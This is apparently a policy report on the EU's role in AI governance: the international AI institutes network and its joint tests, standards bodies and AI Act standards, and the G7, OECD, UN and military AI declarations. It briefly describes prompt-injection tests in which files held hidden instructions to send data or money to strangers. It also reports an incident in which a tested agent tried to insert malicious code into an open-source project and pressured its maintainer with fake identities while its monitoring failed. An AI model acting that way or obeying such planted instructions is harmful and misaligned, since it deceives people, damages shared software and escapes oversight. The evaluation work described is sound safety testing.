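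In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The United Kingdom coordinates the network. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics may also have played a part. Earlier that year the Trump administration had renamed the US institute and given it a mission more focused on innovation and national competitiveness (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

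The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, names the same ten members. Germany, which is not among them, formally launched an institute only on 31 August and plans to join the network. Its earlier lack of an institute doesn't fully explain its absence, because the founders also admitted "government mandated offices", and France took its seat before it had an institute.

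Membership requires little, and the United States and Kenya both kept their seats despite gaps in their recorded participation. The United States attended the network's July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian government (2025), but took no part in the joint test that members published there. Kenya took part in the test but is not on the list of attendees.

### A regulator beside a research institute

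The EU and France each hold one of the ten seats. Some lists name the European Commission as the EU member and others name the European Union, but in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the Commission describes the AI Office itself as the member. In early 2025 the French government formed INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, from existing bodies such as its cybersecurity agency and a computer science institute.

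INESIA has none of the AI Office's powers over developers, so it can test only models that anyone can download or that a company agrees to show it. Its lack of power can also help it see unreleased models, because a developer risks less by showing them to a body that can't punish it than to its own regulator.

Britain's experience suggests that voluntary access has drawbacks. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to its next model. A company can also mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. An institute without powers can't make a company delay a release.

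The network agrees on good practice and lists the questions its members haven't settled, so France's seat gives the EU side another voice in discussions but not an extra vote on anything binding. The other 26 member states have no seat, so governments such as Poland's and Sweden's depend on what the AI Office or France chooses to tell them about those discussions.

### Three joint tests

The members have published three rounds of joint testing, and the EU side did more in each.

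| Results published | Models | Tasks | AI Office's part | France's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Ran no tests | Ran no tests |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking skills | Helped to analyse the hacking results | Supplied a set of hacking tasks |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models, with two more as judges | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages, hacking skills | Ran hacking tests with the UK and Australia | Supplied fraud tasks, translated and graded in French, tried other test settings |

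In the first round, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on the same school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The three teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. Reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, largely because each team had worded its instructions differently.

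If two competent institutes can disagree by nine points on a reading test, they could easily place the same model on opposite sides of a risk threshold for dangerous capabilities. A regulator that relied on such a score to restrict a model would have to defend every test setting used to produce it.

For the second round, members translated 6,000 prompts and checked whether models kept to their safeguards on privacy, crime and copyright in each language. Other AI models graded the responses, and people then reviewed the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the reviewers found errors in the automated grades, particularly in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. One of the two models tested came from Mistral, a French company that the AI Office now supervises.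 The members warned against treating the results as a judgement on whether any model was safe to release.

The third round tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools on their own. The testers gave each agent simulated tools and three kinds of task (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest were vague or carried an unnoticed risk, such as publishing posts when one contained a password.

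The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%, while the best results in an earlier test of ordinary conversation had reached about 99%. This large drop somewhat overstates the danger because the graders also failed agents that refused a harmless request or could not make their tools work. In English, such failures occurred in about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. The AI graders disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient.

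The AI Office contributed to the hacking tests, joining Britain and Australia in running two downloadable models through standard exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the limit on the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) brought almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated their skill.

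France did not take part in running the hacking tests, and the AI Office did not translate or grade the fraud tasks. The two therefore did different work, which is a stronger reason for both to have seats than there is for the EU and its member states to both sign most of the summit declarations. But all three rounds were exercises in testing methods. The models were either already public or not named by the testers, and nobody had to decide whom to warn.

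### Who in the EU gets the warning

If the British institute tested an unreleased model with the company's consent and found that it could help amateurs attack electricity grids, it could tell the AI Office, INESIA, both or neither. Under the Seoul statement, cooperation "may include" sharing information about a model's risks "as appropriate", and the institute might have promised the company confidentiality. In early 2026 the members still considered it an open question what evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, apart from details that would help an attacker.

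If the warning went to France, the government could protect the French grid but could not order the developer to change the model. If it went to the EU's AI Office instead, the office could question the developer but would have little leverage until the company offered the model in Europe.

Developers have a clearer place to report. Under the AI Act, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dangerous ability found in a laboratory doesn't qualify. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market. That report would probably reveal such an ability, but later than an institute with early access would find it.

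The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, where each member state has a representative, before it evaluates a model, and must inform the Board before it acts on an alert from its Scientific Panel. It has no general duty to pass every warning on to member states. All 27 governments would therefore learn that something was wrong once the Office took formal steps, but not necessarily during its informal talks with developers.

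Information can also travel from a national capital to Brussels, but the new German institute shows why that is difficult. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scientific body without regulatory powers. For now, its staff come from two authorities that do have such powers, the cybersecurity authority BSI and the federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Bundesnetzagentur also coordinates supervision under the AI Act in Germany (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

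Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will be reluctant to show the institute unreleased models, because the Bundesnetzagentur could use the findings to ask the Commission to investigate. They suggest that the institute might pass only general findings to the two authorities and withhold anything about a particular developer. That would probably help the institute get access, but it would also block the most obvious way for a German discovery to lead to action in Brussels.

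Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action after a German finding, and when the AI Office would have to become involved. The German government has not settled either point. The best answer may be a narrow exception to confidentiality, agreed with developers in advance, under which the institute would identify a model to the AI Office if it found that the model posed an imminent danger to life or critical infrastructure. Some developers would refuse access on those terms. But without such an exception, the institute could not report the danger to the only regulator able to act, which would limit its usefulness even if it had good access to models.

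### When the warning is a security matter

Article 346 TFEU allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Act's national security exception applies whatever type of body a government entrusts with the work, so it can cover a research institute as well as an intelligence service. The Court of Justice expects a government that relies on Article 346 to justify doing so, but it would take a lawsuit for the Court to examine that justification, and the Commission can't sue over a warning it doesn't know about.

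Germany's institute may well work on national security, because the government's National Security Council decided to create it. It is also meant to examine laws for crises, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). If it classified a finding about a model's ability to attack German banks, the AI Office could be evaluating the same model without knowing about the finding. The institute could also be unaware of the Office's findings, since the Office has no duty to send Berlin its raw test results.

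Pralle and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, so a threat to one country's infrastructure may not qualify. Specialised models that fall outside the Act's general-purpose category would not qualify either, though some, such as those trained on genomes, could help somebody design a pathogen. A national institute can study both, which is the strongest reason for a member state to have one even though the EU supervises the large models.

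Until such institutes are fully working, governments depend on what others send them. Pralle and colleagues make this point about Germany, which already has exchanges with its British and French counterparts, but it applies more strongly to smaller member states without an institute.

Publication avoids some of these problems. In July 2026 an agent being tested at the British institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute published an account, including its own failure to monitor the agent, so every EU government could read it at the same time. But an institute can't safely publish instructions for attacking a power grid. A foreign institute with such a finding would do best to write separately to the AI Office and to each national government at risk, because no rule guarantees that one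 will tell the others.

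## Standards bodies, where national members vote

Two institutes in the testing network gave the same model different scores, partly because they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Standards bodies settle details of this kind. In these bodies, engineers, companies and officials write technical documents that anyone may follow, and EU law gives some of these documents legal weight. Only national standards organisations vote, not the EU, so EU countries already vote separately there. Under the AI convention, the EU wants to cast their votes for them.

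### One country, one vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the standards that companies use worldwide. They share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 has worked on AI since 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the subcommittee's secretariat, according to ISO.

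The members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, DIN for Germany and AFNOR for France. According to the Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*, each country has one vote, regardless of its population, economic size or number of experts. The EU can't join because it isn't a country. Outside organisations can at most become liaisons, which may comment on drafts but not vote.

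Under the ISO/IEC directives, a draft international standard must pass two tests:

- At least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members, the national bodies that have undertaken to work actively in the committee, must be in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes cast, including those of observer countries, may be against.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. If only participating members vote, the second test is harder to pass because it requires three quarters of the votes.

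Suppose 40 participating members vote, 16 of them from EU countries, and nobody abstains. The table compares that case with two others, one in which all 27 EU countries vote and one in which the EU casts a single vote in their place. In each case, 24 non-EU countries also vote.

| EU side | Votes cast | Votes needed to pass | Outside votes the EU side needs to pass a text | Votes needed to block | Outside votes the EU side needs to block a text |
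|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 national bodies | 40 | 30 | 14 of 24 | 11 | None |
| 27 national bodies | 51 | 39 | 12 of 24 | 13 | None |
| One EU vote | 25 | 19 | 18 of 24 | 7 | 6 of 24 |

If the 16 national bodies from the EU voted separately, any 11 of them could stop a text, but even all 16 could not pass one without support from more than half of the other countries. If the EU had a single vote instead, it would need six allies to stop a text.

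Few drafts reach a final ballot with that much opposition, because committees try to settle disputes beforehand. Blocking votes matter mostly during drafting, when other delegates have good reason to change a text that 11 countries dislike. An adopted ISO standard creates no legal duty by itself. Companies follow it by choice or because a government or customer requires it.

### From a request to a legal presumption

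The AI Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. It leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, governs the process:

1. The Commission drafts a request, and a committee of member state officials votes on it. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
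2. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. National bodies appoint its experts.
3. The national bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and the law.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

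From that point, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A regulator can rebut this presumption only by showing that the AI system breaks the law even though the company followed the standard.

To adopt a European standard, CEN and CENELEC require a majority of the national members voting and a larger majority when votes are weighted by country size, much as in the Council of the EU. Germany's vote therefore counts for more than Malta's, whereas the two count equally in ISO.

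Members that lose a vote must also accept the result. EPB Center, which promotes standards on the energy performance of buildings, notes that a new European standard becomes the national standard in all 34 member countries and that each national body must withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. Germany's national body, DIN, could ignore an ISO standard it had voted against, but if it lost a vote in CEN, it would have to publish the standard as a German one.

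### How the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements connect the two routes

ISO and CEN made the Vienna Agreement in 1991, and IEC and CENELEC made the similar Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. Under each agreement, one side can lead the drafting and both can vote in parallel on the same text. French and German delegates can therefore vote on one document twice, once under each organization's rules.

If ISO approves a text and CEN rejects it, CEN may write its own standard on the subject, as EPB Center explains. If CEN approves the text and ISO rejects it, CEN may publish it as a European standard, provided the two organisations agree to stop seeking a common solution, according to an ANSI Q&A. European countries that lose in ISO thus have a second chance in CEN, while Japan and the United States do not.

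Europe has already used its freedom to diverge for the AI Act. In 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission considered using it for the AI Act's rules on quality management but ruled it unsuitable, because the two texts defined "risk" differently and had different overall aims. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act uses the word for harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and still sell a system that unfairly rejects job applicants.

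The decision was reasonable, but another country could ask the EU to justify departing from international standards. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are expected to base technical regulations on those standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. How far the rules cover AI software is unsettled.

### The 2022 change and the worry about foreign companies

A third European organisation, ETSI, writes telecommunications standards. Companies join it directly, including foreign groups with a European subsidiary, and the largest hold the most votes. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission objected that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. The main worry was that the interests of American and Chinese technology groups might prevail in standards that help decide what complies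 with EU law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) put the point more politely, noting that "practices" in the organisations had changed. Since July 2023, the Commission may send requests only to an organisation that leaves three decisions to national standardisation bodies alone:

- whether to accept or refuse a request
- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

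The reform changed less at CEN and CENELEC, where national members already voted. It mainly affected countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. CEN-CENELEC (2023) apply the rule by reserving the three decisions for members from EEA countries whenever the Commission has requested the work. The British, Swiss, Turkish, Serbian and North Macedonian members can still take part in that work, but not in the decisions. British experts can therefore help draft a standard for the AI Act that the British national body has no power to adopt or reject.

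The rule does not control who writes the drafts. A foreign company's European subsidiary can still put forward an expert through a national body, and the Commission cannot tell from JTC 21's records how often this happens. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said the only affiliation it can see on the committee's internal platform is the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to use information from meetings in a way that reveals who the other experts are or whom they represent without consent.

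Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained that large technology companies were overrepresented in JTC 21. The Commission answered that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. That figure is self-reported, and the Commission admits that it holds no official statistics. An association for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, which is better evidence against the complaint. But the confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, so it can't send many people to technical meetings.

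### Whether EU members vote as a bloc in ISO

AICGS (2011), a US institute for German studies, reported that American standards organisations and a growing number of American companies had long argued that European countries vote together in ISO and IEC and so effectively control them. In SC 42, for example, the United States has one vote for its large market, while the EU's single market can have up to 27.

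The best voting evidence comes from the American side, and it weakens the complaint that European countries vote as a bloc. According to ANSI's questions and answers, a review of voting patterns had not shown widespread European bloc voting to be a problem in ISO, although there might be isolated cases. ANSI adds that European countries joined ISO long before they unified their market. ANSI's members would gain most from proving the complaint, so its doubts carry some weight. But the review covered ISO as a whole, and final votes are a poor measure of influence if most of the bargaining happens earlier. To check for bloc voting in SC 42, outsiders would need the country-by-country results, which mostly circulate inside the committee.

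European standards bodies say they are independent of the EU and of one another. DIN and AFNOR, the German and French members of ISO, are private associations that consult companies, researchers and others at home to reach their positions. German carmakers and French software firms can want different things, and no EU institution can order either body to vote a certain way. In 2014 the Court of Justice held, in a case about wine standards, that the Council could set a common position for member states in an international organisation that the EU had not joined. However, that organisation's members were governments, while ISO's are national standards bodies. The ruling against Sweden over the chemical PFOS has no direct equivalent here either, because it relied on the duty of sincere cooperation, which falls on member states.

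This reply is mostly right about how votes are cast, though less so for countries such as Ireland and Luxembourg, whose standards bodies are public authorities. It is also hard to reconcile with the EU's own law, because the 2022 regulation gave national bodies more power on the ground that they are "best placed" to ensure that European standards organisations respect the "interests, policy objectives and values of the Union". An American critic could fairly ask why bodies that protect the EU's interests in CEN would not also do so in ISO.

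The Commission has now given such critics another argument. In October 2026 it proposed replacing the 2012 regulation with one that would strengthen EU coordination in international standardisation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission executive vice-president, said that Europe must "continue to set the rules". The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the plan includes an expert centre to provide "strategic steering". The European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. If they adopt it and the centre starts advising national bodies on ISO ballots, European votes will look much less separate.

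### The standards for the AI Act are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and an updated request in June 2025 gave them until August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay is one reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

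When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, which they call exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on a draft is positive, they publish it without a second vote and leave the comments received for the next edition. This saves time, but it takes a vote away from the national bodies, which the 2022 reform had given the final say. A national delegation that spots a serious weakness during the enquiry can vote against the draft, but if it is outvoted, companies may rely on the weak version until a new edition appears.

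By October 2026 the Commission had cited only one of the standards. Four examples show how far the work had come:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by the end of July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to national members for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Reached enquiry in May 2026, about eight months late; publication forecast for January 2027 |
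| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Reached enquiry in May 2026, about 15 months late; publication forecast for May 2027 |

The dates for the last two come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. If the forecasts hold, companies will have the logging standard about six months before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The Commission must also assess each standard before citing it. EN 18286 took nearly three months from publication to citation, so the schedule is tight but possible.

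CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is generous in declaring that the quality management standard "changes everything", since the standard mainly supports one article of the AI Act. A company can use it to show that it has proper procedures, but will need the other standards to benefit from a presumption that the AI system itself conforms to the Act.

### No standard for frontier models

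None of these standards covers frontier models as such. The Commission's request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, and as of October 2026 it had requested no standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The Code of Practice serves in place of a standard, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance. A frontier developer that also sold a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, could use EN 18286 for that system, but this would bring no compliance benefit for the underlying model.

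A quick replacement is unlikely. The first AI standard took about three years and five months from request to citation. If the Commission requested a frontier standard in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would be cited around the middle of 2030. By then its tests might well be useless, since developers have saturated many benchmarks within a year or two. The October 2026 proposal aims to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, which would still be too slow. It would also let companies rely on interim documents until the full standard is ready, which might help frontier AI more than the shorter average time.

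A frontier standard would also give national bodies a formal say in a field that the Commission otherwise supervises alone, which has some appeal as a check on the AI Office. But the companies with the most expertise would also have the most to gain from an easy test, and national delegations would have to judge drafts that few of their own experts could check. For now it is probably better to keep the Code of Practice, which is easier to revise, and standardise only the stable parts, such as how to document a test or secure model weights.

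### Who answers for a weak standard

Suppose the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard that is too weak, and attackers break into a system used to allocate hospital beds. The company followed the standard. Two judgments of the Court of Justice help determine who is responsible.

*James Elliott Construction* (Case C-613/14, 2016) began with cracks in the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. The builder blamed crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard written by a private organisation. The Court held that it could. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect by publishing its reference. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard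 did not bind a national court deciding whether the goods were fit for sale under national law.

In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were protected by copyright and on sale. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it in *Public.Resource.Org* (Case C-588/21 P, 2024). It held that there was an overriding public interest in access to the standards because they are part of EU law.

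Under these rulings, the hospital could probably still sue the company under national law. A regulator would find it harder to fine the company, because it would first have to rebut the presumption. The hospital could read the standard and ask a court to interpret it. Neither judgment makes CEN, CENELEC or the national bodies liable for a badly written standard.

The Commission, which chose to cite the standard, told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the technical content. The Ombudsman asked how that was consistent with *James Elliott*, which requires "detailed monitoring" of the work. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting and check the final text, but maintained that the content belongs to the standards organisations and that it may not interfere. Seven of its officials, five of them from the AI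 Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, were registered in JTC 21 as observers, who could comment but not vote.

The Commission is responsible for a standard's weaknesses if it knows the draft is weak, can refuse to cite it and cites it anyway, even though its distinction between writing a standard and approving it is fair. It could also write "common specifications" itself under the AI Act, which would make it clearly responsible for them, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

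After a standard is cited, a member state's one formal remedy is to object that it does not satisfy the law. The European Parliament can also object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard. It therefore judges objections to its own decision, although a government that lost could go to the Court of Justice. Governments outside the EU can't object in this way. Once the AI convention is in force, Japan could raise a weak standard with the EU but not with Germany, even if DIN had cast a decisive vote for it.

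Accountability is weakest before citation, when the experts make most of the choices. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, so the 2024 judgment gives no right to see them. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Its reading of the judgment, which concerned published standards, is plausible, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that citizens learn who shaped a rule only after it has taken effect, if at all. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but under the 2025 shortcut a sound comment might change nothing until the next edition.

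On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission. The proposed regulation would impose transparency duties on standards organisations and give the public free access to standards developed under EU law. Parliament could also insist that the regulation require experts' employers to be published. This modest change would let outsiders check whether the 2022 reform has limited foreign companies' influence or only moved it into the drafting.

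## The EU's place in the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and military AI declarations

The EU usually takes part in the political forums that discuss AI, but it has no vote in most of them. It joins G7 meetings without being one of the seven, helps to draft texts at the OECD and speaks at the United Nations as an observer. Its member states endorsed the main declarations on military AI, but the EU did not. No European government took part in the talks on advanced AI that the United States and China held in the autumn of 2026.

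### Nine leaders in a group of seven

The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no founding treaty and takes no votes. The EU has attended since 1977, and the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council now both take part, making nine leaders in total. The EU joins in the leaders' statements but does not hold the rotating annual presidency. France, Germany and Italy represent themselves, while the other 24 member states are represented only through the EU's two presidents, unless the host invites them as guests.

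In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders published guiding principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and can't do, share information about incidents and protect model weights. Its list of risks includes help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves.

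The G7 governments addressed the code to companies and promised very little themselves. Each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way, and no government has to report whether its developers follow it.

Only companies report. At the G7's request, the OECD drew up a questionnaire on topics such as risk evaluation, security and incident management, and opened it in February 2025. Developers fill it in voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Of the 13 companies that pledged at the launch to take part, seven were Japanese and six American. Twenty organisations had reported when the OECD published the first answers that April.

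The questionnaire improves on the pledge companies made in Seoul, which let each company choose its own format, because readers can compare answers to the same questions. But a company describing its own testing has an incentive to make itself look good. If a French developer ignored the questionnaire, neither France nor the EU would have to explain this to Japan.

Within the EU, the AI Act's binding rules have largely superseded the code. The code matters more in countries without binding rules, such as Japan, whose 2025 AI law has no penalties.

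### The OECD principles

The OECD Council adopted its AI Principles as a recommendation in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Recommendations aren't legally binding, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry them out.

The EU and its member states adhere to the principles separately. At the time of the revision, 22 of the 27 member states belonged to the OECD and adhered as members. Malta and Romania, both non-members, had adhered by their own choice. The EU adheres in its own name under a 1960 protocol to the OECD's founding convention, which lets the Commission take part in the organisation's work. The EU helped to write the principles because Commission officials join discussions and can propose changes to drafts, but they can't vote when the Council adopts a text.

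As with the summit declarations, nobody has specified which parts fall to the EU and which to its members. This rarely matters for broad principles such as fairness and transparency. It could matter for the sentence on control, strengthened in the 2024 revision, under which there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm. The AI Office would be responsible for this with commercial frontier models, while Germany would be mostly responsible for a system run by a German ministry.

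Under the OECD's AI recommendation, a committee must report to the OECD Council on how adherents are carrying out the principles. Its first report led to the 2024 revision. The committee looks at policies in general and doesn't rule on whether any adherent has kept its commitments. The OECD can review countries more strictly when governments want it to. Its working group on foreign bribery, for example, examines each country in turn and publishes its criticisms by name. If the OECD reviewed the AI Principles in a similar way, it would have to decide whether to examine the EU, its members or both.

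### An observer at the United Nations

Only states can join the United Nations. The EU has been an observer in the General Assembly since 1974, and a 2011 resolution gave it more rights than most other observers. Its representatives can speak early in debates, have documents circulated and present proposals that the EU member states have agreed on. They can't vote, co-sponsor a resolution or put forward candidates, and the Assembly votes on an EU proposal only if a UN member state asks it to.

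In the UN General Assembly, each of the 27 EU governments casts its own vote, so together they have 27 of the 193 votes. This is nearly the opposite of the AI convention, in which the EU would speak and vote alone.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The report must be useful for policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is separate from the EU's own Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office.

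The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments and others with a stake in AI. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador became co-chairs of the Geneva meeting.

Two EU members had leading roles that the EU, as an observer, could hardly have taken itself. Neither body can enforce commitments. The experts can describe a danger from frontier models, but governments do not have to respond to their report, and the Dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs. The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military AI.

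### Which EU states endorsed the military texts

Finabel (2026), a body in which European armies cooperate, finds no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, in the EU or internationally. Governments have produced two sets of non-binding texts. The United States led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The other texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started and which have taken place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain.

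| Text | Endorsing states | EU members among them | EU members missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, as of November 2023 | 46 | 26 | Poland |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | 27 | None |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 61 | 27 | None |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | 22 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia |

The first row comes from the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Poland probably joined soon afterwards. By March 2024, 54 states had joined, and Austria and Portugal were among the countries chosen that month to chair working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, which the EU sent to the UN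 in 2025, describes all 27 members as signatories of the declaration and the first two REAIM texts.

The figure for Seoul comes from Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), and the last row comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's undated list, *A Coruña Declaration*. That list has grown since the summit closed. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, only 35 of the 85 participating countries had signed by then, and the United States and China had not. Some of the five missing EU members may still sign.

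That may not be the full explanation, because all five had endorsed the Seoul text. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint quotes Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, as saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Poland had warned the UN a year earlier that reflection on military AI "should not lead to over-regulation" (Republic of Poland (2025)). The five are all on NATO's eastern side, where governments have the most immediate reason to want freedom to arm, but Finland and Romania are in a similar position and both endorsed the later text.

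REAIM (2026), the text agreed in A Coruña, goes further than the Political Declaration on some points. It calls for audit trails, procedures for reporting incidents and a responsible official in each relevant ministry. It lists loss of control among the risks and warns that capabilities, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", might outpace the methods for checking them. But governments share information only voluntarily and where national security allows, and the text imposes no reporting obligations.

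### Why the EU does not endorse them itself

National security is each member state's own responsibility, and the AI Act does not cover military systems, so the EU has no common rules on military AI that would give it a reason to act alone. The military AI declarations also mostly concern armies. The first measure of the Political Declaration is that "States should ensure their military organizations adopt and implement these principles", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The EU has no army and runs its military missions with units that its members lend.

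The EU may legally endorse a non-binding text if the Council approves, and REAIM invites "regional and international organizations" as well as states. The harder obstacle is political, because decisions on foreign and security policy generally need unanimity. The Council could therefore hardly have endorsed the A Coruña text for the EU while five governments were holding back.

The EU could make its own commitments on military AI because it funds weapons research. The European Defence Fund has a budget of several billion euros, and its founding regulation already bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people, with an exception for some defensive systems. An EU endorsement could have added commitments on testing and record-keeping for the AI projects that the fund supports. At present the principles apply to those projects only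 through the member states whose companies and armies take part.

### Speaking for 27 without signing

In May 2025 the EU's diplomatic service spoke about military AI at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva "on behalf of the EU and its Member States" (EEAS's *EU statement* (2025)), and several candidate countries joined the statement. In the joint reply to the UN, the EU insisted that humans must keep judgement and control over the use of force, and warned that the speed of AI systems could cause accidental escalation. It welcomed the REAIM summits and called the Political Declaration "a valuable contribution", but made no commitment of its own.

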